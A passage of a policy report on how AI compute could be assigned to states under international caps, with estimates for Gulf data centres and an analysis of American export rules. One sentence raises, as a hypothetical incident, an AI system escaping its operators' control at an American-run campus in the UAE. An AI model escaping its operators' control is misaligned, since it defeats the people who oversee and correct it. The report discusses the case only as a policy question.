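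None of these three drafts sets a compute total for any state or a ratio between states. Nor do the numerical thresholds in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* outlines other proposals, including a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button", but does not mention national shares. A plan with such shares may well exist, but the best-known drafts contain almost nothing on them that negotiators could copy.

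The comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten also suggests which rule the existing proposals could support. Seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are, but only two would make compute providers check who their customers are. If governments implemented these proposals and later added allowances, they would have most of what a host rule needs and little of what a user rule needs. They might then choose the host rule for convenience, regardless of its other merits. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty frictions out of their assessment, so it does not help governments choose between the rules.

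### Why allowances make the question harder

Because a ban on large training runs applies to everyone, assigning a site to a state only determines who must report it, admit inspectors and punish violations. This is partly why the drafters could leave "jurisdiction" vague.

If an agreement gave each state its own allowance, whether a state was within its limit would depend on which compute was assigned to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the UAE has an allowance of 150,000 H100-equivalents. Emirati companies already own, run and use 100,000 at home, and an American developer wants to rent a new campus there with another 100,000. Under a host rule, the UAE would be 50,000 over its limit. Under a user rule, it would still have 50,000 to spare, and the United States would have to fit the new campus within its own allowance.

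Mistakes in assigning compute would also matter more under allowances than under a ban. Under a ban, listing a campus twice means extra paperwork, and the serious error is to leave it out. With allowances, double counting would deprive the parties of 100,000 H100-equivalents that they were due under the agreement, while a gap would let the world's total rise 100,000 above the agreed level. A state also has some reason to claim a site under a ban, because the claim brings authority over it, whereas under allowances it would do best to control a site that counts against another state's allowance.

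Some agreements would fall between these two types. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China, alarmed by a powerful new American system, threatens war and obtains an agreement that lets it monitor American AI development while being monitored little itself. The scenario has no compute allowance, but attribution still matters a great deal, because the agreement would be close to worthless to Beijing if American companies could move their work to Abu Dhabi, out of reach of China's inspectors. The 80 per cent figure would also depend on whether it covered chips on American soil or chips that American companies own.

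The 2025 draft also has a clause that could unintentionally lead to allowances. Under Article VI, the Executive Council may limit the total number of AI chips made worldwide each year, leaving enough to replace old chips and allow a modest expansion. The draft does not divide this total among countries. Sales between parties have a presumption of approval, so at first the chips would probably go to the buyers with the most money. But if chips became scarce, governments would very likely argue about shares, and someone would have to decide whether a shipment to Microsoft in Abu Dhabi counted against the American share or the Emirati one.

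### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Governments are far from agreeing to any of this. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the US government calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions compute or allowances. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and the dialogue and channel do not really change that.

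The United States has also been wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

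Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the next steps on 10 November, about a week before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He did not list limits on compute among the topics.

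Even the incident channel could raise a small version of the attribution problem. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. It is unclear whether Washington would have to alert Beijing if an AI system escaped its operators' control at an American-run campus in the UAE, which is not part of the channel.

The question could arise more directly if the talks progressed. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages from today's world to a full agreement and beyond. In the second stage, American and Chinese officials would have secure channels, and each country would confidentially disclose information about its most consequential AI systems every year, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Before its first disclosure, the American government would have to decide whether to list the sites that American companies run in the Gulf.

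## How national totals change with the rule

Counting the Gulf sites towards the United States' total would change it little. On current estimates, the first phase of Stargate UAE would add less than 2 per cent to the AI compute already in the United States. The UAE and Saudi Arabia started with very little compute, so a single campus can multiply their totals. The attribution rule could therefore decide whether they stay within an allowance or far exceed it.

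No dataset applies all four rules to the same chips. Researchers have counted compute by location, owner, operator and user, but in different years and with different methods, and every count has large gaps.

### Counts by location

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses public information to assign about 500 large systems to the countries where they stood. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so one extra system can shift the shares noticeably. The American total is about five times the Chinese total in 16-bit arithmetic, on which these shares are based, but nearly eight times in H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000), which give newer chips credit for their faster 8-bit arithmetic.

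Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest count by location, uses customs records and figures for domestic chip production. It places 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Customs records can cover chips that no company has announced, but they are unreliable where smugglers are involved. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inspectors applying a host rule would have to find those chips.

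Counting sites instead of chips can put either China or the United States first. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the regions where six large cloud companies offered services and found 27 with AI chips in China and 22 in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits the United States with 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country. Neither count shows how many chips the sites contain, and none of the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed, including three from cloud companies, could or would provide numbers.

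The census is still a useful record of where the Gulf started. The UAE had three cloud regions, none of which offered the Nvidia chips in the survey. Saudi Arabia had two, one of which offered a chip from 2017. The census didn't cover private clusters, so the true totals may have been higher.

Zoe Hawkins, one of the census's authors, and colleagues have since proposed a scheme with three levels: the territory where the compute stands, the nationality of the company that provides it, and that of the chips' vendor. Territory corresponds to the host rule. The provider's nationality is close to both the owner and operator rules, which assign compute to the same state when a cloud company runs its own machines. The scheme has no level for the user. The vendor's nationality would make a poor attribution rule. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips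 they could identify, so a vendor rule would count most compute outside China against the United States, including machines that Americans neither run nor use.

### Counts by owner and by user

Ownership is equally concentrated. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The full American share must be higher, because smaller American cloud companies and xAI also own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent, about half of China's share by location. Smuggling probably explains part of this gap, since the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. If the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates, the smuggled chips would add around three percentage points to the Chinese share.

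Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing chip sales among buyers, using financial disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. This method can show who bought the chips but not where the chips went. The figure for Microsoft therefore includes its machines in both Abu Dhabi and Virginia, and nobody outside the company can easily separate them.

The count by user has the largest gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers at the end of 2025:

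| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million of the 20 million, a little under a third. All five count as American under the ultimate-parent convention. Without it, Google DeepMind's share could count against the United Kingdom, because the company has its headquarters in London. The rest of the world's compute went to users the dataset does not cover, including ordinary businesses, universities and governments. Applying a user rule would require knowing those users' nationalities and counting the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, which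 Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude.

### Operators outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues counted by operator, though only outside the United States. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. The wording of the question may have favoured government-backed projects over ordinary commercial clouds.

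American companies operated 18 per cent of these projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, American companies operated 27 per cent, which accounted for 56 per cent of the value. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects, which accounted for 5 per cent of the value, though this is probably an underestimate because public data on China are scarce.

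The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of that has an American operator, to 84 per cent, if all of it does. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75 per cent of the value.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could claim some jurisdiction over. They take 54 per cent as the share located in the United States and add 48 per cent of the rest:

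0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

This is not quite the total under an operator rule, because it includes every data centre on American soil, even those run by foreign companies. The 54 per cent also comes from a count of very large data centres in general, not just those used for AI. The same sum gives about 88 per cent with Epoch AI's 72 per cent for AI compute and the 56 per cent for AI projects abroad. Both results are rough, but they suggest that an operator rule would give the United States a noticeably higher total than a host rule.

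### What investment value can stand for

Few projects publish their chip counts, so Richardson and colleagues use investment value as a substitute. This is reasonable for comparing projects of about the same age if the investment figures include the chips. Computing equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre and sells at similar prices worldwide (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026).

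Investment value is a poor substitute for compute when the money buys something other than chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loan agreements that Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund signed with Humain in November 2026. One loan, of up to $293 million, is for chips that draw roughly 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. The grid loan is the bigger AI investment by value, but it buys no compute.

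A dollar also buys more compute each year. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW at $7.6 billion, or about $30,000 per H100-equivalent. It puts the full 1 GW at $37.9 billion, or about $19,000 per H100-equivalent. Comparing an old project with a new one by dollar value would therefore make the old one look too large.

The dataset ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals of May 2025, so its figures for operators exclude Stargate UAE. Adding that campus at Epoch AI's price, and counting it as American-operated, would raise the American share of value from 48 to about 53 per cent. Saudi Arabia was already one of only five countries where the researchers found both American and Chinese operators.

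### Turning megawatts into H100-equivalents

Stargate UAE and Humain's planned 84 MW expansion illustrate what each rule would do in the Gulf. Humain estimates that its expansion will hold about 27,000 chips, or roughly 320 per megawatt. The low estimates below apply that ratio to both projects and count each chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the value Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's GB300. The high estimates for Stargate UAE come from Epoch AI.

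| Project | Power | Chips at 320 per MW | Low estimate (H100-equivalents) | High estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain: American customer's part | 50 MW | 16,000 | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Humain: whole expansion | 84 MW | 27,000 | 67,000 | 170,000 |
| Stargate UAE: first phase | 200 MW | 64,000 | 160,000 | 250,000 |
| Stargate UAE: full size | 1,000 MW | 320,000 | 800,000 | 2,020,000 |

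The ratio of 320 chips per megawatt averages two different figures. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that 14 MW will go to about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 430 per megawatt. The other 70 MW, which includes the American customer's 50 MW, will go to about 21,000 chips of the newer Vera Rubin generation, or 300 per megawatt. The newer chips draw more power, but each also does far more calculations, so 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip is almost certainly too low for them.

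Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE allows for this improvement. It implies about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the first 200 MW and 2,210 for the remaining 800 MW. The high estimate for Humain uses 2,210 per megawatt for its Vera Rubin chips and counts each B300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Using the 2,210 figure for Vera Rubin is an assumption, because Epoch AI's page does not name the chips it expects in the later Stargate UAE buildings.

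The high estimate for Stargate UAE's first phase is more credible. The low estimate works out to 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The largest existing sites have many more per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's figures: about 1,180 at xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and about 1,240 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

Part of the difference may come from how companies state power. IT power is what the chips and the equipment around them draw. Cooling and other overheads make the facility's total 20 to 50 per cent higher. If Humain's 84 MW is the facility's total, its ratio is too low to apply to Stargate UAE's IT power. Epoch AI treats Stargate UAE's 1 GW as IT power, but if it is the facility's total, the low estimate for the full site would fall from 800,000 to about 530,000.

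The full site could thus hold between 530,000 and 2 million H100-equivalents. For the 5 GW campus as first planned, Humain's ratio gives 4 million, while an older Epoch AI estimate, which its compilers call very rough, gives 20 million. The higher figure is as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Inspectors inside a declared facility could avoid most of this uncertainty by counting the chips, but negotiators setting allowances years ahead could not.

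### The two projects under all four rules

The next table tests the four rules against invented allowances. It rests on these assumptions:

1. After everything else has been counted, the UAE and the United States each have 500,000 H100-equivalents of unused allowance, and Saudi Arabia has 100,000. These amounts are the same under every rule, which is a simplification.
2. G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE, Oracle and OpenAI operate them, and OpenAI uses all of them.
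3. Humain owns and operates all the chips in its expansion. The American customer uses 50 MW, and Saudi customers use the other 34 MW.
4. Every planned chip is installed, and the leases are long and exclusive enough for the user rule to treat them as stocks.

Figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents. Where a cell has two ranges, they are for Stargate UAE's first phase and its full size.

| Rule | UAE (500 unused) | Saudi Arabia (100 unused) | United States (500 unused) | Over its limit at full size |
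|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 160–250, then 800–2,020 | 67–170 | 0 | UAE, perhaps Saudi Arabia |
| Owner | 160–250, then 800–2,020 | 67–170 | 0 | UAE, perhaps Saudi Arabia |
| Operator | 0 | 67–170 | 160–250, then 800–2,020 | United States, perhaps Saudi Arabia |
| User | 0 | 27–60 | 200–360, then 840–2,130 | United States |

With only the first phase running, the UAE and the United States would both be within their limits under every rule. With the full site running, one of them would exceed its limit, and which one depends on the rule. This is true even at 530,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest figure for the full site.

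Saudi Arabia's position depends instead on which conversion estimate is used. Under the host, owner and operator rules, it would be well within its limit on the low estimate and 70 per cent over on the high one. Under the user rule, it would be within its limit on both estimates, because the chips the American customer uses would count against the United States.

Some of the assumptions about roles could easily be wrong. If G42 became American, Stargate UAE's chips would move to the US column in the owner row. If G42 turned out to be the operator, they would move to the UAE column in the operator row. The datasets do not settle these points. Epoch AI's older dataset names the owner as "Stargate (OpenAI)", but its current entry does not. The commercial directory Data Center Map lists OpenAI alone as the operator of the first two buildings and does not mention Oracle.

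### Who gains from each rule

No government appears to have said which rule it would prefer under a system of allowances, so the preferences below are inferred from the numbers. A state "gains" here if less compute counts against its allowance.

Under the host rule, the United States would gain, since its companies could build and rent in the Gulf without using any American allowance. China would gain to the extent that its companies rent machines abroad. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would lose, because they plan to host far more compute than their own companies are likely to need. The smaller their allowance, the fewer foreign tenants they could accept.

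Under the owner rule, national totals would depend on who buys the chips. The UAE would gain from sites like Microsoft's, where an American company probably owns the machines, but not from Stargate UAE as long as G42 owns the chips and remains Emirati. Saudi Arabia would gain little if Humain bought most of its own chips. Both governments would have a reason to let foreign customers bring their own chips.

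Under an operator rule, hosts that rely on foreign cloud companies would gain allowance. In 26 of the countries that Richardson and colleagues studied, American companies were the only operators they could link to any investment value. In eight others, Chinese companies were the only ones. The United States would lose the most allowance, though it might gain authority. Richardson and colleagues argue that American operators give the US government a way to regulate AI abroad, which would matter more if export controls became less effective.

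The Gulf states would gain most from the user rule, because they could fill large campuses with foreign tenants and keep their whole allowance for domestic use. The United States would lose because the biggest known AI developers are American. Smaller states such as the Netherlands could lose too. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, the industrial part of Neom, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. At Humain's ratio of chips to power, 50 MW is 16,000 chips, or at least 40,000 H100-equivalents. These would count against the Netherlands if the agreement treated Nebius, and not its customers, as the user.

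Governments' statements about sovereignty are the nearest thing to an official position. Richardson and colleagues cite India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, both of which present domestic data centres as a way to protect national or European interests. That reasoning supports a host's claim to authority over the machines on its territory. But under a host rule, the same governments would have to use their own allowances for American cloud companies' data centres there, so they might argue that location should decide who controls a data centre while the company's nationality should decide whose allowance it uses.

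Who gains would also depend on how the agreement set the allowances. If each state's allowance were based on what it held at some past date, a state would do best under a rule that assigned it a lot of compute on that date and little afterwards. A host rule with a 2025 baseline would give the United States around three-quarters of the total and the UAE very little. The UAE would want a later date, because its largest campus opened just after that baseline. Even a short delay could matter, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Negotiators would have to settle the rule and the baseline date together.

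## How American export rules counted chips abroad

The United States has come closer than any other government to counting AI chips against countries. It could attempt this because its export controls cover American-designed chips even after they have left the country. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have capped the chips that most countries could import and set separate limits for approved American companies. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule is therefore good evidence of how officials would design such a count, but not of whether it would work.

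Its aim was also narrower than that of an international agreement. BIS wanted to keep the largest clusters of chips in the United States and friendly countries, and out of China's reach, but it did not try to limit the world's total.

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then made exceptions. As BIS set it out, there were three groups:

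1. The United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies there could generally get chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions.
2. Macau and the states under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The existing strict controls on them stayed as they were.
3. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. These had caps.

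BIS wrote the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The standard cap for one country was 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which gives

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100-equivalents.

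A government could double this cap to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by making commitments to Washington. If G42 owned the chips and had no special status, the first phase of Stargate UAE, at 160,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, would have exceeded even the doubled cap.

The caps applied to chips shipped over a period, which PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* gives as 2025 to 2027, rather than to the total a country held. Chips that had arrived earlier would not have counted, and presumably neither would chips that a Chinese company had designed and made without American technology. An international agreement with a host rule would need to count both.

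### A Microsoft site and a G42 site in the same country

Large data centre companies could avoid the country caps by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting security and reporting conditions in return for easier access to chips. The status available to a company depended on where it was headquartered. JD Supra explains that universal status was for companies from the first group of countries and national status for companies from the third. ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says that a company with universal status needed only one authorisation to build anywhere except in embargoed countries. National status also required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States.

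Universal status came with limits on where a company could put its chips. The conditions that BIS attached to it contain these figures:

- No more than 25 per cent of a company's AI computing power could be outside the first group of countries, so at least 75 per cent had to be inside.
- No more than 7 per cent could be in any single country outside that group.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States could have no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

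Each percentage was a share of the combined TPP of all advanced chips owned by the company, its subsidiaries and its parents. BIS thus counted a company's chips by ownership, then set how much of that total could go to different locations.

Suppose that Microsoft and G42 had each planned a site in the UAE with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose also that Microsoft had universal status and owned 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide (an invented figure), and that G42 had no validated status. Reading the provisions together, the two sites would have counted against different limits:

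| | Microsoft's site | G42's site |
|---|---|---|
| Company's home state | United States | UAE |
| Limit that applies | Microsoft's 7 per cent for a single country | The UAE's national cap |
| Size of the limit, in H100-equivalents | 280,000 | About 50,000, or 100,000 with government commitments |
| Share of the limit used | 36 per cent | 200 per cent, or 100 per cent |

Microsoft could have opened its site without using any of the UAE's cap. G42's site would have used the whole doubled cap, leaving nothing for other Emirati buyers. National status would have let G42 get more chips, but only if the two governments reached an arrangement.

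Who owned the building would not have mattered much. BIS's general conditions allow a validated end user to use its chips at its own facility or at one over which it "demonstrates effective control". Microsoft could presumably have met that test in a data hall rented from an Emirati landlord.

The percentage limits favoured companies that were already large. Under the 7 per cent limit, an American company would have had to own at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 100,000 in the UAE. Humain's 500 MW site for xAI would hold about 400,000 at Humain's own ratio of chips to power. If xAI owned them, it would have needed 5.7 million worldwide to stay within the limit, and it was using about 0.62 million at the end of 2025. If Humain owned them, they would have been eight times Saudi Arabia's standard cap. The site could hardly have gone ahead at that size unless Humain obtained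 national status.

G42 would have gained little by moving its headquarters to the United States. The move might have made it eligible for universal status, but nearly all its chips would still have been in the UAE, far more than the 7 per cent limit allowed. Becoming a subsidiary of a very large American company would have worked better, because BIS would have counted the whole group's chips together.

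### Tests for operators and users

Other conditions depended on who ran a data centre or who used it. A validated company could store the weights of the most advanced AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training) in many third countries, but only at a facility owned or operated by a company from the first group of countries. It needed BIS's permission to train such a model outside that group, or to rent out computing power for that purpose to a company headquartered outside it. The rule allowed fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with further training) up to 25 per cent of the original training computation. It put no new restrictions on using finished models over the internet, wherever the customer was.

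BIS therefore tracked users closely only for the activity it feared most. This was probably sensible, since it would otherwise have had to establish the nationality of every business that sent a query to a chatbot. Limiting tracking in this way would be harder under an agreement with national allowances, because chips that answer queries can usually train models too.

Validated companies would also have had to keep something close to a register. Every February and August, each would have reported its group's chips to BIS by facility, including purchases, transfers, installations and losses through damage, failure or resale. It would have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Export records would have shown which kind of status a shipment relied on, because the US Census Bureau's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* set up separate codes for the two kinds. Unlike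 the register in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, this one would have linked chips to an owner. But the companies would have supplied the figures themselves. BIS could have audited their records and sites, but no other government would have had a right to see the figures.

### Objections to the caps

American partners and allies protested against the rule, as did the industry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When BIS, by then under President Trump, announced the rule's withdrawal, it repeated two of the complaints. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

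BIS had addressed the first complaint in the rule's text. It accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad, and that foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It argued that the exceptions would keep the rule from affecting most trade and that the controls would apply only at the frontier of AI development. This is a reasonable defence of the licensing system, but it doesn't show that the paperwork would have been light. The conditions for validated companies ran to 19 numbered paragraphs and included a ban on windows in server halls.

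The second complaint is harder to answer. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were outside the first group, and no exception for individual companies would have changed that. BIS justified the grouping by the risk that chips or models would be diverted to China, and by whether a country's companies would use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. A government that considered itself a close ally could easily take offence at being judged on either. States negotiating an agreement could at least bargain over their allowances, but the result would still be a published list of allowances, with some states near the bottom.

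Another weakness is that the caps were fixed, while the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In November 2025, G42 received approval for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or about 87,500 H100-equivalents, which is most of the doubled cap for the whole country.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS promised a replacement when it dropped the rule. The government then made separate arrangements for particular countries and companies rather than issuing a single replacement. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

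### Fifty per cent as a test of ownership

BIS tried a different ownership test in September 2025. It keeps lists of foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods. Fenwick notes that these restrictions historically did not apply to a company just because a listed company owned it, so a subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. The affiliates rule extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, "individually or in aggregate", in the words of Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS modelled the rule on the US Treasury's long-standing test for financial sanctions.

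Adding up owners' shares by nationality would help classify companies with no single majority owner, and G42 or Humain might be in that position after a share sale. If three American companies each bought 20 per cent of G42, it would count as American because together they would hold 60 per cent.

However, the affiliates rule would need changes before it could divide compute between states. Its threshold of "50 per cent or more" would make a company owned half by Americans and half by Emiratis both American and Emirati. That does no harm on a blacklist, which only determines whether a restriction applies, but with allowances the company's compute would be counted twice.

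Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* (2025) confirms that the test covered indirect ownership, which raises another difficulty. Suppose an American company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a data centre company. If the test is applied level by level, the data centre company is American, although the American company's share of its value is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). Following control in this way is defensible, but it would let an investor with a minority of the money decide which state's allowance the chips used.

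Checking ownership was difficult too. Fenwick reports that the rule caused trouble for businesses that could not easily find out who owned their customers. A verifier would have more power than an exporter to demand this information, but would need it for every chip owner, including those in countries that keep company ownership secret.

The affiliates rule was in effect for six weeks, from 29 September 2025 until BIS suspended it on 10 November after trade talks between the United States and China. Thompson Hine notes that the suspension applied to all countries, although the White House had presented it as part of a deal with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. So in December 2026 a listing again applies only to the company named, and the two governments now bargain over what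 counts as ownership.

### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) infers that American export controls did not bar a data centre from serving customers it could not have shipped the chips to. If a Malaysian company had bought chips lawfully, kept them in Malaysia and rented all of them to a developer in Beijing, a count by location or by ownership would have accurately assigned every chip to Malaysia. Neither count would have shown that the user was in Beijing,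 which was the fact Washington cared about most.

How much Chinese companies rent in this way is uncertain, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, said that restricting the practice would reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in South-East Asia, with Malaysia especially exposed (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, citing Bloomberg). That suggests Chinese tenants are a significant part of the market there, but not how many there are. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That is a different problem from renting, because an accurate count by location would catch chips that physically moved.

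Members of Congress tried to pass a law to cover renting. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in September 2024, would have made remote access to controlled technology subject to export control law. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

The executive branch then acted under its existing powers. The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Systems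 that recommend products or posts to customers are exempt.

The rule regulates the chips behind a cloud service, including later transfers and changes of use, but does not declare cloud computing itself to be an export. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies on a large scale after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements significant but contestable, so some suppliers may argue that they did nothing wrong.

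The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). That is tiny beside a Gulf campus, but 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about 19 days. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share work as a unified whole. Under the rule as Morrison Foerster describe it, though, a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without any of the sites needing a licence. Training one large model across those sites would be slow and awkward, but it would be much easier to run many copies of a finished model.

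A user could also get round the rule by changing its nationality. A Chinese developer could move its headquarters and parent company to Singapore while its staff stayed in China. The department expects data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. These checks should catch crude attempts, but would be less effective against a company whose founders had actually moved.

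### The rules in December 2026

There are no national caps today. The controls now in force use several of the same tests, however, and the country where the chips stand is only one of them:

| Situation | Treatment | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, sent from the United States to China | Case-by-case review, if conditions are met | Location |
| The same chips, sent to a Chinese company's site in a country that is not embargoed | Presumption of denial | Nationality of the company receiving them |
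| Chips sent to the UAE | Licence, unless the recipient and every end user are on the approved list | Location, recipient and user |
| Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, with an exemption for companies that have an American headquarters or ultimate parent | Location and nationality |
| Chips for a data centre anywhere that serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence, with case-by-case review | User |

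The first two rows come from a rule that BIS issued in January 2026. Under that rule, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Johor. According to JD Supra, corporate structure alone can disqualify an application from the more lenient review.

The exemption in the fourth row extends the distinction the Diffusion Rule made between Microsoft and G42 to five new countries. A data centre with an American parent and one with a Malaysian parent can hold identical chips in the same Malaysian business park, but only the one with the Malaysian parent will have needed a licence. The American company's exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan.

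The Gulf states are not among those five countries, but the rule on Chinese users applies there too. If Humain rented more than about 760 H100-equivalents to a Chinese developer, it would risk losing access to the chips it needs for everything else. The Commerce Department has also put pressure on host governments by threatening import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia said in November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips. A host government that wants to keep its supply of chips may therefore have to find out who the tenants are, even if it owns neither the chips nor the building.

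## How arms treaties and emissions accounts handled the same problem

The United States wrote its export rules alone, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to accept how it assigned chips to states. Negotiators of arms and climate agreements had to settle similar questions with the governments that stood to lose from the answer. They too dealt with things located in one state, owned by another and controlled by a third. Their solutions are useful evidence, but chips differ from missiles, tanks and ship fuel in ways that limit how far negotiators of an AI agreement could copy those solutions.

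### Missiles with an owner and a warhead supplier

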